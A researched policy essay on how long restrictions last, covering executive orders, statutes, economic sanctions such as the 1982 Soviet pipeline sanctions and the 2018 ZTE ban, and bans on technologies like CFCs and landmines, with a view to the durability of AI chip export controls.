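An executive order, which is a written instruction from the US president to federal officials, should be one of the easiest policies to undo because a new president can revoke it by signing another. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had never revoked about 75 percent of them. New presidents revoke their predecessors' orders selectively. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017.

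That figure ignores censoring. A better guide is Lowande and Poznansky's estimate that a president had an 11 percent chance of revoking an order during the next presidential term. Spread evenly over four years, that is a hazard of about 3 percent a year, well above the rate for narrowly passed referendums. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the president who signed the order had belonged to the party that controlled Congress. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI when he returned to office, which puts it in the minority of orders revoked during the next term.

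However, presidents of the same party as the signer made most of the revocations, and in 29 percent of cases the president was revoking his own order. Many revocations are probably routine cleanup or changes of mind rather than partisan reversals.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, used survival analysis to study the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, and concluded that an order's lifespan depends on its origins and the later political climate. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower adds that orders written during conflict between the president and Congress last longer because they tend to be of higher quality and have wider agreement. These results are fairly fragile. Lowande and Poznansky got broadly similar results after correcting errors in the data, including 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president, but they could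 make most of the effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other variables they included. The effect of disagreement between the signer and a later president was the most robust.

Counting other kinds of change also lowers the survival rate sharply. *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents later altered half of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders in more than one group. The 50 percent figure overstates the real change, because fewer than 1 percent of the amendments essentially rewrote an order. Still, a small amendment can matter a great deal if it changes the one number that a control depends on.

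### Outcomes that cannot be undone

Lowande and Poznansky are mainly interested in "outcome immutability", which means that an order's results are hard to undo. Some orders release, move, alter or assign government property or staff. If a president sells a building or declassifies a document, a successor can't easily reverse the result and so has less to gain from revoking the order. Presidents revoked 21 percent of orders of this kind and 30 percent of the rest.

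Suppose a president issues an order opening a stretch of coast to oil drilling. A later president can revoke the order, but that won't restore the oil that companies have already extracted. Revoking it also prevents less future drilling, because companies have already leased many of the best sites.

A policy's effects can outlast the policy, as a recall of police equipment shows. In 2015 President Obama recalled certain military surplus from local police forces, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. The police returned it within six months, and the Defense Department had most of it destroyed. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but that didn't bring the equipment back. The value of controlled equipment in police hands fell slightly, from $1.17 billion at the end of Obama's term to $1.13 billion at the end of 2018.

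The prison at Guantanamo Bay is a less clear example. It held about 240 detainees when Obama took office in 2009. He ordered it closed within a year but never managed to close it. Officials had gathered little evidence fit for a trial, and some of what they had came from coercive interrogation. As a result, they could not prosecute many of the detainees or easily persuade other countries to take them. Lowande and Poznansky acknowledge that political opposition also kept the prison open, and it is hard to say which obstacle mattered more.

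Presidents can repeatedly reverse and reinstate orders that have few lasting effects. President Reagan barred US aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. From Clinton to Biden, each president who took over from the other party then reversed his predecessor's position.

Most chip controls are closer to the aid policy than to the scrapped vehicles. They stop only future sales, and only for as long as officials keep refusing licences. Lowande and Poznansky sorted many of the orders by phrases in their titles, putting those that continue export-control regulations in the reversible group and those that impose sanctions or freeze property in the other. Their classification describes what an order does and doesn't predict whether a particular rule will be reversed, but it seems right for chips. A control does have one permanent effect, since a rival can't recover the years it spent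 short of computing power. But chips that have shipped can't be recalled, so a government can reverse a restriction much more easily than a decision to allow exports.

The statistical support for outcome immutability is moderate. After Lowande and Poznansky allowed for political conditions, a 6.6-point difference in revocation rates remained in the next presidential term. They also expected a change of party to matter less for orders with lasting outcomes. The estimates were consistent with this, but the difference between the two kinds of order was too uncertain to confirm it.

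*Persistent Unilateral Action* offers a different explanation, which is that an executive action lasts if it strengthens the interest groups that will defend it. This is also discouraging for chip controls, because chip designers have a clear financial reason to oppose them, while the main intended benefit, national security, is spread over the whole public. Some American AI developers have a commercial interest in keeping the controls, since they gain when Chinese competitors are short of chips, but that interest is less direct.

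### Federal statutes and programmes

Congress rarely repeals a major law. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) built a database of these repeals and found only 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years, according to *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*. New majorities usually want to repeal more laws than that. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa lists the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, among the laws that Republicans might try to reverse after winning the 2024 elections.

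Repeals cluster when a united party takes control after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1994. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* adds that repeals become more likely as voters remove the members who passed the law, and less likely when the House and Senate are far apart politically. According to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"*, the risk of repeal for landmark laws rises for about ten years after enactment and then declines. Opponents of a statute usually have to win several elections before they can repeal it, which helps explain the early rise.

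The risk of reversal for the October 2022 chip rules is still rising if they behave like landmark statutes, but may have already peaked if they behave like referendums. An agency can rewrite an export rule without waiting for a new majority in Congress, so the risk probably arrives sooner than for statutes. Chip controls haven't had four quiet years, and even if they had, that would be weak evidence of safety under the statute pattern.

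Amendments are harder to summarise than repeals because they can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) argues that conditions when a major law is passed affect whether Congress later changes it, particularly whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress and how far the House and Senate disagreed. It also argues that complex laws are more likely to change because their effects are uncertain at the start. The chip rules are similarly complex, and their effects were uncertain when they were introduced.

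Spending programmes turn over much faster than laws. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found that Congress often restructures or ends federal programmes, contrary to the common belief that they never die. They argue that this happens most when the parties' strength in Congress has changed a lot since a programme began. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes a sample of all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and reports a spike in terminations in the Reagan administration's first year.

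The contrast with referendums fits the idea that attention leads to reversal. Many programmes need new money from Congress every year, so legislators have to revisit them whether or not the public is interested. Chip controls don't need annual funding votes, but officials revisit them nearly as often because the technology changes.

### Surviving on paper

Many of the policies in these counts are trivial, and some have had no effect for years. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 executive orders at once, which the White House described as "obsolete or inactive". Until then, a researcher would have counted them all as still in force. Afterwards they made up about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's original data, although revoking them changed almost nothing. Without Reagan's order, the share of executive orders that presidents ever revoked would fall from about 25 to 19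 percent. The raw figure is therefore a poor measure of how often presidents abandon policies that matter, and it could be too high or too low.

Trivial policies don't account for the whole pattern. When Lowande and Poznansky left out ceremonial orders, such as those that create medals or close offices for a holiday, presidents had still never revoked 74 percent of the rest. The orders with lasting outcomes were also more significant on average, according to an independent rating. Freitas-Groff found no difference in durability between more and less important referendums, using both a five-point rating of their impact and official forecasts of their effect on state budgets. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete increased the effect of passing a referendum.

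Loosening is a bigger problem for these counts. The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, survived more than fifty repeal votes between 2013 and 2016 and another serious attempt in 2017. A count of repealed statutes would record it as a success. But Scheffler (2024) points out that Congress and the courts repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect and some with hardly any public notice. Scheffler concludes that the law is now far more modest in several respects than the one the president signed.

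Freitas-Groff's figures have a similar limit. They show whether a policy "or a version of it" was in place, so the 80 percent could include states that kept a rule but relaxed it. This is a reasonable way to study whether votes have lasting consequences, but the share of policies that survive at their original strength must be lower than 80 percent, by an amount the referendum data don't show.

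## The view that controls move with bargaining: evidence from economic sanctions

Unlike most state ballot measures, a restriction aimed at another country gives a foreign government a reason to want it removed, and that government can offer something in return. On the third view, such a restriction is partly something to trade, and it tends to end when the two governments strike a deal or when a new government with different goals takes over.

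Most of the evidence comes from economic sanctions, which governments have imposed and lifted hundreds of times. Researchers call the government that imposes a sanction the sender and the country it sanctions the target. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) describes the standard model, in which a sender keeps a sanction for as long as it expects the benefits to outweigh the harm to itself. Lost trade gives the sender a reason to lift the sanction. But a leader who has publicly demanded a concession from the target suffers politically if they lift the sanction without getting it. Grauvogel and Attia think this model is useful but too simple, because senders often ease a sanction, stall and then tighten it again.

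### How often senders lift sanctions, and why

The International Sanctions Termination dataset covers sanctions by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organisations. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel 2023) counts 399 cases that were already running in 1990 or began later, of which senders had lifted more than 73 percent by 2018. GIGA's web page for the project, *The Termination of International Sanctions*, gives more than 74 percent. Both figures are lower than the 85 percent that *Easier In Than Out* gives for a smaller set of cases.

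According to GIGA, a German research institute, fewer than a third of the 399 cases, or at most 133, ended with the target complying in full. Senders lifted sanctions in about 291 cases, so in at least roughly 158 cases, about 40 percent of the total, they lifted sanctions without full compliance.

Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020), in *The termination of international sanctions*, studied what leads to each kind of ending. Targets were more likely to comply if their economies were weak or their politics unstable. Senders were more likely to give up after a change of leadership at home, or if they were politically aligned with the target. A change of leadership may matter because a new leader has not staked any reputation on the original demand and may answer to different supporters.

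It is unclear how strongly the leadership effect applies to the United States, because earlier work by McGillivray and Stam, which Grauvogel and Attia cite, tied it to leadership changes in non-democratic countries that impose sanctions. If it does apply, it matters for any five-year plan, since every five-year period includes a US presidential inauguration, though not always a new president. The effect of political alignment works in the other direction for chip controls, because the United States and China are rivals.

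The design of a sanction also affects how long it lasts. Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions ended sooner if the sender had clearly stated what the target must do, and lasted longer if the sender changed its goals or invested in monitoring. The US chip controls don't set out any condition that China could meet to end them, so on this evidence they should last longer than a typical sanction.

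### Why recent sanctions look short

The Global Sanctions Database is larger and goes back further. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, use its latest version, which has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Among cases that have ended, those from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, those from the 1960s about 9 years, and those from the 2010s only 2.7 years.

Censoring distorts the comparison between modern sanctions and those of the 1950s, because sanctions from the 2010s have had far less time to end. A sanction from 2015 could count only if it ended within about eight years, whereas one from 1955 could have lasted 60 years and still have counted. Modern sanctions therefore can't be assumed to last about a fifth as long, as the uncorrected comparison suggests.

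Suppose a government imposes five sanctions that will last 1, 2, 4, 15 and 30 years. If it imposed them in 1950, all five would have ended by 2023, after an average of 10.4 years. If it imposed them in 2015, only the first three would have ended by 2023, after an average of 2.3 years. Averaging only the sanctions that have ended makes the second set look less than a quarter as durable, although the two sets are identical.

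Some of the decline may be real, but the averages can't show how much. The problem is even clearer for sanctions from the 2020s, because 95 percent of them are still in force and the few that have ended must have been very short.

Felbermayr and colleagues also report that 5.4 percent of sanctions from the 1950s are still in force, a higher share than for sanctions from any of the next three decades. Across the whole period, senders lifted many sanctions quickly and kept a few for decades. The average duration describes neither group well, and a planner needs to know which group a new control is likely to fall into.

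### Compliance and giving up as separate risks

A factor that makes the target of sanctions more likely to comply may make the sender less likely to give up. Counting all endings together would hide this, so competing-risks models estimate a separate hazard rate for each kind of ending. Medical researchers use these models when patients may die of several causes.

Caetano and co-authors (2023), whose work Felbermayr and colleagues summarise, applied such a model to 539 sanctions in the Global Sanctions Database that began between 1994 and 2018. In each year, a sanction can continue, end because the target complies, or end because the sender gives up. Unlike the simple averages, the model allows for censoring.

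Targets were less likely to comply with trade sanctions than with financial or military sanctions, and senders were more likely to abandon them. Export controls on chips are closer to trade sanctions than to the other types, so plans that depend on chip controls may face the same problems.

Cost to the sender may be part of the reason, since an export ban takes sales from the sender's own companies. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that senders keep financial and travel sanctions longer because these cost them little. However, the competing-risks study found that senders were also more likely to give up on travel sanctions, so cost can't be the whole explanation.

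By 2018, 362 of the 539 sanctions had ended, and Caetano and co-authors attribute 76 percent of those endings to compliance. GIGA's figure is under a third, but it covers only full compliance, whereas Caetano and co-authors also count partial success and negotiated settlements. The success ratings in the Global Sanctions Database also rely on public documents and the sender's own announcements, and a retreating government has good reason to announce a success.

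### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1981–1982

In 1981 the Soviet Union was planning a 3,000-mile pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply the compressors that would push the gas through the pipeline, but they needed rotors patented by the American company General Electric, according to *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for the US Congress (Hardt and Gold, 1982). The Reagan administration already opposed the project because it expected the gas sales to pay for Soviet purchases of Western technology and to make US allies dependent on Soviet gas.

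Poland's government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. On 29 December President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and announced sanctions that stopped US companies from selling it equipment for refining and transmitting oil and gas. General Electric could no longer export $175 million of rotors and other parts. But the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make the rotors itself, so on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign companies working under US licences.

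The European allies refused to comply. France ordered its companies in July to honour their contracts, and Britain gave similar orders to four companies in August. Later that month a French freighter left Le Havre for the Soviet Union with three compressors, and the US government barred two French companies from receiving any American goods or technology. Four senior officials then advised Reagan to soften the penalties, and the administration limited them to oil and gas equipment. By early October it had also penalised British, Italian and West German companies. Meanwhile, Soviet officials reported that a Leningrad factory had assembled its first large turbine as a substitute.

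The minutes of the 9 November meeting (National Security Council, 1982) record why the administration gave up the sanctions. Secretary of State George Shultz expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline eventually, and thought sanctions still in force then would look like a failure. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige said the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies and countries found ways around them. He also feared that Alsthom-Atlantique would take General Electric's customers. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected that Poland's situation was getting worse. He described the allies' proposed deal as mostly "an agreement to consider an agreement" and wanted to keep some sanctions until the allies made firm commitments.

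Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than eleven months after imposing them. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said that the allies had agreed not to sign new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, and to strengthen controls on strategic goods. According to a Reagan Library transcript, when reporters asked whether he had caved in to the Europeans, he replied that the sanctions had "served their purpose".

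Reagan made this bargain with the allies, whose companies could supply what American companies could not. The sanctions had not achieved their stated aim, since Poland was still under martial law, but Reagan got something in return for them. Baldrige's argument also connects bargaining with the view that controls weaken over time. A government that expects a control to weaken has a reason to trade it early, while other governments will still offer something for its removal. The control may then end years before the technology has spread.

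Some older controls remained, including the 1978 controls on equipment for finding and producing oil and gas. US officials had approved every licence application under the 1978 controls until late 1980, according to the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*.

### The ban on supplying ZTE, 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, depended heavily on American parts. In 2017 it paid US companies more than $2.3 billion, the Lincoln Daily News reported. In March that year it admitted to illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea and accepted a $1.19 billion penalty. The settlement included a seven-year ban on receiving American goods and technology, which the US government suspended on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement's terms.

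ZTE had told the U.S. government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, the employees responsible, but instead paid them bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the ban, which was to run until 13 March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). By 10 May ZTE had suspended all its major operations, Fortune (2018) reported.

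Three days later President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. He gave the reason as "Too many jobs in China lost" and said he had told the Commerce Department to "get it done!" A Wall Street Journal report quoted by WBUR (2018) said the tweet surprised many of Trump's advisers and the agencies involved had not discussed the policy beforehand. Its headline linked ZTE to talks on farm tariffs. Later that week Trump wrote that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal", according to VOA.

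Under a new settlement in June, ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow. It replaced its board and senior managers and had to accept BIS-chosen compliance officers for ten years. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 13 July, 89 days into a term of almost seven years. *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018), a law firm's client alert, noted that members of Congress from both parties supported a bill to restore the ban.

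The trade talks seem to explain why the government reopened ZTE's case, since Trump ordered officials to find a way to get the company back into business before it had agreed to any settlement terms. The settlement then determined what ZTE had to do in return. The U.S. Department of Commerce could still reasonably describe the outcome as compliance, because the terms were harsh and the settlement's stated purpose was "to modify ZTE's behavior."

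A control can be at risk of being lifted because it works. The ZTE ban had not worn away in the sense that Lewis describes, since ZTE had found no other suppliers and had nearly collapsed. That made lifting the ban more valuable to China, and so more useful to an American president who wanted a trade deal.

Two famous cases show how quickly bargaining can end a control, but not how often it does. In each case the president acted under existing powers, without waiting for Congress to change the law.

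### Sanctions that come back

A sanction lifted under a bargain may return if the bargain fails. The United States lifted its nuclear-related sanctions on Iran in January 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored the sanctions. The change of president led the United States to resume sanctions, so the leadership effect can work in either direction.

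Governments have also eased and then tightened sanctions on countries other than Iran. Grauvogel and Attia describe how the Obama administration began easing restrictions on Cuba in 2014 and Trump later announced new ones. The European Union lifted sanctions on Fiji and Togo, then reimposed them on the same grounds. The ZTE settlement likewise allowed BIS to reactivate the ban at any time during the next ten years if the company broke the terms.

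A dataset that records only the first lifting would therefore make some sanctions look permanently lifted when they were later reimposed. For a safety plan, though, a control that lapses for two years and then returns isn't nearly as good as one that never lapsed. Reimposing a ban on buying oil cuts off the target's income again, but reimposing a ban on selling chips leaves the target with every chip it bought during the lapse.

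### Coercion and denial

Most of this evidence concerns coercion, in which the sender wants the target to change its behaviour and will lift the sanction if the target does. The US chip controls are mainly denial, in which the sender wants to keep something from the target. A denial control has no natural end, except perhaps when the rival catches up or stops being a rival.

The difference should make denial controls last longer. They can't end through compliance, as many sanctions in the data did. Officials can also see some results without waiting for the target to give in. IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute, judges that sanctions have a poor record of coercing targets and a better record of constraining them, although the constraint is harder to see. Attia and Grauvogel mention the Western arms embargoes on China, which have lasted for decades with no sign of relief. These closely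 match the chip controls in target and purpose, but weapons have fewer civilian buyers to lobby for their release.

The rate at which senders give up on sanctions, though, is not a reliable estimate of the total risk that a denial control faces. Suppose that 10 percent of sanctions end each year because the target complies and 5 percent because the sender gives up. A control that nobody can comply with would face a risk of 5 percent a year only if the two risks were independent, as Caetano and co-authors assume. The risks are probably not independent, since some senders hold on because they expect the target to give in soon and might otherwise have given up earlier.

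A denial control can also end in exchange for something unrelated to its purpose. A sender that has made a specific demand can judge an offer against it, and its leaders may be embarrassed to accept less. Without a demand, the sender could accept almost anything the other side has, including farm purchases or help with a different dispute. The standard sanctions datasets would be a poor guide to how often this happens with technology controls. The Global Sanctions Database has no detail on products, and in 2023 trade sanctions affected only about a fifth of the country pairs under sanctions of any kind.

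The two purposes are also hard to separate. Reagan announced the pipeline sanctions as a response to martial law in Poland, but they also served his administration's earlier aim to stop or delay the pipeline. The officials who cared most about Soviet technology wanted to keep the sanctions, but lost to colleagues who cared more about the alliance and American exporters. A president can use a denial control in negotiations without changing its text. This possibility became important when the US government decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 chips to China.

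The rate at which senders lift sanctions is therefore probably too high an estimate of the chance that a control will be reversed if neither government is offering to trade it. Once the control becomes part of a negotiation, that estimate may be much too low, and outsiders may get no more warning than ZTE's suppliers did.

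## Have bans on dangerous or disputed technologies held?

Governments aimed most of the controls described so far at other countries. They did not object to supercomputers or pipeline rotors, which their own companies kept selling at home. Other restrictions exist because people fear or dislike the technology itself.

The three views differ on whether fear makes a restriction last. If controls erode because sellers find ways around them, fear helps only where it also leaves few people wanting to buy. If policies last because nobody gets round to repealing them, a ban on something frightening should be especially durable, since a politician who lifts it will be blamed for any accident. But fear also keeps a subject in the news, and Freitas-Groff found that heavily covered referendum policies were modestly less likely to persist. If controls change as governments bargain, a domestic ban should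 be fairly secure, because foreign governments usually offer nothing for its removal.

### Eight bans and where they stand

| Restriction | Start | Legal form | End or present state | Main cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Voluntary moratorium among scientists | Ended in 1975; US safety rules followed in 1976 and still apply in a looser form | Evidence that most experiments were safe |
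| US funding of gain-of-function research | 2014 | Government funding pause | Ended in 2017; a new pause began in May 2025 | New review process, then the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Mostly from 1997 | National laws and a non-binding UN declaration | Still in force in dozens of countries | No major change |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1987 | Treaty | In force and much stricter than at the start | Stronger evidence and better substitutes |
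| National nuclear power phase-outs | Italy 1987, Belgium 2003, Germany 2011 | Referendum or statute | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023; Belgium repealed its phase-out in 2025; Italy's government approved a bill that year to allow new plants | Energy prices and security, climate policy |
| US civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Agency regulation | President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025 | Quieter designs and pressure from aircraft makers |
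| Anti-personnel landmines | 1997 | Treaty | In force, but five European members left in 2025–26 | Fear of Russia |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | 1998 | Informal halt to approvals, then national opt-outs | Most EU countries still grow none; negotiators agreed in December 2025 to exempt many gene-edited crops | Trade dispute, then new breeding methods |

Only the ozone treaty and the cloning laws have lasted without a substantial loosening. Four of the others moved towards loosening in 2025: the nuclear phase-outs, the supersonic rule, the landmine treaty and the crop restrictions. Russia's invasion of Ukraine contributed to two of those changes by raising European gas prices and alarming Russia's neighbours, so bans that look unrelated can fail at the same time.

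The US rule against civilian supersonic flight over land had been in place for 52 years when a 2025 presidential order told regulators to replace it with a noise standard. Supersonic aircraft produce a loud boom along their whole path, and thousands of residents complained when the government flew jets over Oklahoma City in 1964 to test public tolerance. Because the rule limited speed rather than noise, it made no allowance for quieter aircraft. Hardly anyone fought it for decades, since ordinary jets served most passengers well enough.

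In Europe, the formal restriction on genetically modified crops ended, but its effect remained. EU countries stopped approving new crops in 1998 and resumed in 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 2006. But in 2015 the EU allowed each member to ban cultivation, and more than half did.

Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, usually to learn how it might evolve. The US government paused funding for some of it in 2014 after accidents at federal laboratories, lifted the pause in December 2017, and imposed another in May 2025. Anyone relying on a continuous pause would have had to do without one for more than seven years.

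The cloning bans have faced little pressure. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few people want a cloned child enough to accept such odds. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, yet it has had no verified case either, so it is hard to tell how much bans elsewhere have done to prevent cloning.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. British researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed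 to eliminate CFCs. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* credits their continued meetings with gradually raising their ambitions.

UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that by 2011 members of the Montreal Protocol had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent, mostly ahead of schedule. The UN's weather agency, WMO, now puts the phase-out at over 99 percent and expects the ozone layer to recover to 1980s levels by the middle of the century. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the 2025 hole was about 30 percent smaller than the record hole of 2006, though weather also affects the hole's size from year to year.

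Substitutes were an important reason for this success. The American company DuPont had a quarter of the CFC market in the late 1970s. It identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. Producers still opposed regulation at first, arguing that switching would be too hard. They later accepted it, partly because of growing competition from countries such as India and Mexico, as GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* explains. A ban would protect the established companies' market because they could switch quickly, unlike their new competitors. CFCs were also only one of their many products, whereas an oil company that gave up fossil fuels would have little left to sell.

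The treaty also made it costly to stay out, because members could not trade certain chemicals with non-members, according to the Rapid Transition Alliance, a network that studies fast social change. A shared fund paid developing countries for the extra cost of complying. The Conversation's *Saving the ozone layer* adds that members tried to help a country that missed its targets before punishing it. The 46 countries that ratified at the start included all the major producers, and the rest of the world had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

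Some people violated the ban on CFCs. Smugglers ran a black market in the 1990s, and in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. Scientists could detect the renewed emissions from air samples, which would not reveal a secret AI training run.

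The main replacements, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed to cut those too, extending the treaty to a harm its founders had not set out to prevent. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the change, according to the WMO.

### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 scientists could join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. Some worried that a modified gut bacterium might escape and spread drug resistance or cancer genes. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments. The request had no legal force, but almost all scientists appear to have complied.

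The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules in 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The rules still prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

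The NIH then repeatedly relaxed these rules. Tests showed that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and no accident occurred. Companies had also begun to see profits, and by 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. Many biologists who had supported the moratorium lobbied against bills in Congress that would have made the rules law. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no advance approval from the NIH.

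*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty to halt dangerous AI development, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions on research. Asilomar is good evidence for that claim, but it is weak evidence that such prohibitions last, because the researchers who imposed the moratorium also had the authority to end it and had always described it as a pause for assessing the risk.

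Replacing the moratorium with safety rules loosened the control rather than reversing it, and was arguably the correct response to the evidence. Still, a plan that depended on the experiments not happening would have failed within a year. It would have worked for much longer if it had depended on laboratories taking precautions instead.

### The landmine treaty

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have since finished destroying their stocks, which held more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

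Finland joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2012, even though Finns overwhelmingly believed their defence depended on mines. Majamaa (2017), in *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, argued that Finland saw its security as tied to a strong and cohesive international community. That judgement changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's report *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* finds several causes, including political shifts in Finland and the United States, but gives most weight to new assessments of how Russia fights. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, describe a Russian defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, whose dense minefields helped blunt Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive.

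The five withdrawals from the landmine ban treaty took less than a year. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland's prime minister followed in April, and its parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave (Counter-IED Report, *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*). All five countries had given formal notice by 20 August (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026), and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026.

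The treaty bars a member at war from withdrawing until the war ends. This safeguard seems to have encouraged the five countries to leave before they were at war. Delval and Rogers argue that they left while they still lawfully could. Ukraine, which is at war, is therefore still bound. It announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but other members say the treaty doesn't allow that.

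The number of members that left the mine ban treaty understates the damage, because most of those that expected to need mines left, while members with little use for them stayed. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 countries are still bound, and only about 3 percent of members left. But of the eight members with a land border with Russia, five left and Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations. The other two are Norway and Belarus, which is Russia's ally.

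Leaving the treaty didn't give these countries mines straight away. Finland had destroyed its old stock, and Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces initiate anti-personnel landmine procurement and training* reports that it started buying mines and training with them again after its exit on 10 January 2026. It plans to acquire a million mines, according to Overton's *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026), and expects to have the full capability by the end of 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026). The treaty thus delays Finland's full capability until about two years after its exit. Lifting an export control on chips would take effect much faster, since the manufacturer could ship existing stock as soon as officials allowed it.

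### What surveys of restraint have concluded

The research group AI Impacts has investigated three cases in which people held back from a valuable technology. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them as nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose. Jeffrey Heninger did the case studies, and his colleague Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

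Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back technologies worth billions or even trillions of dollars, especially when enforceable regulation supports those norms. One reason is that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for blocking something that would have gone well. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper to build until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number under construction, which left builders fewer chances to learn how to lower costs.

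Norms against a technology can depend on very few people. Geoengineering was close to taboo among climate scientists until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, one of the most influential, published a paper on it. The number of papers on the subject then grew more than twentyfold in two years.

Korzekwa is most unsure whether anyone was strongly tempted to break the restrictions. Faster COVID-19 vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned more by running challenge trials. If nobody can make much money by breaking a restriction, the fact that it held doesn't show that fear can outweigh the desire for profit.

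Heninger goes further in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, arguing that ordinary regulation has held back single industries for around fifty years while the rest of society carried on, so a long pause in AI would not require a global police state. He also thinks it is easier to stop a technology from being invented than to stop it spreading afterwards. One commenter objected that politicians will find AI harder to restrict than nuclear power because it pays off much sooner, as a company can train and deploy a system within a year.

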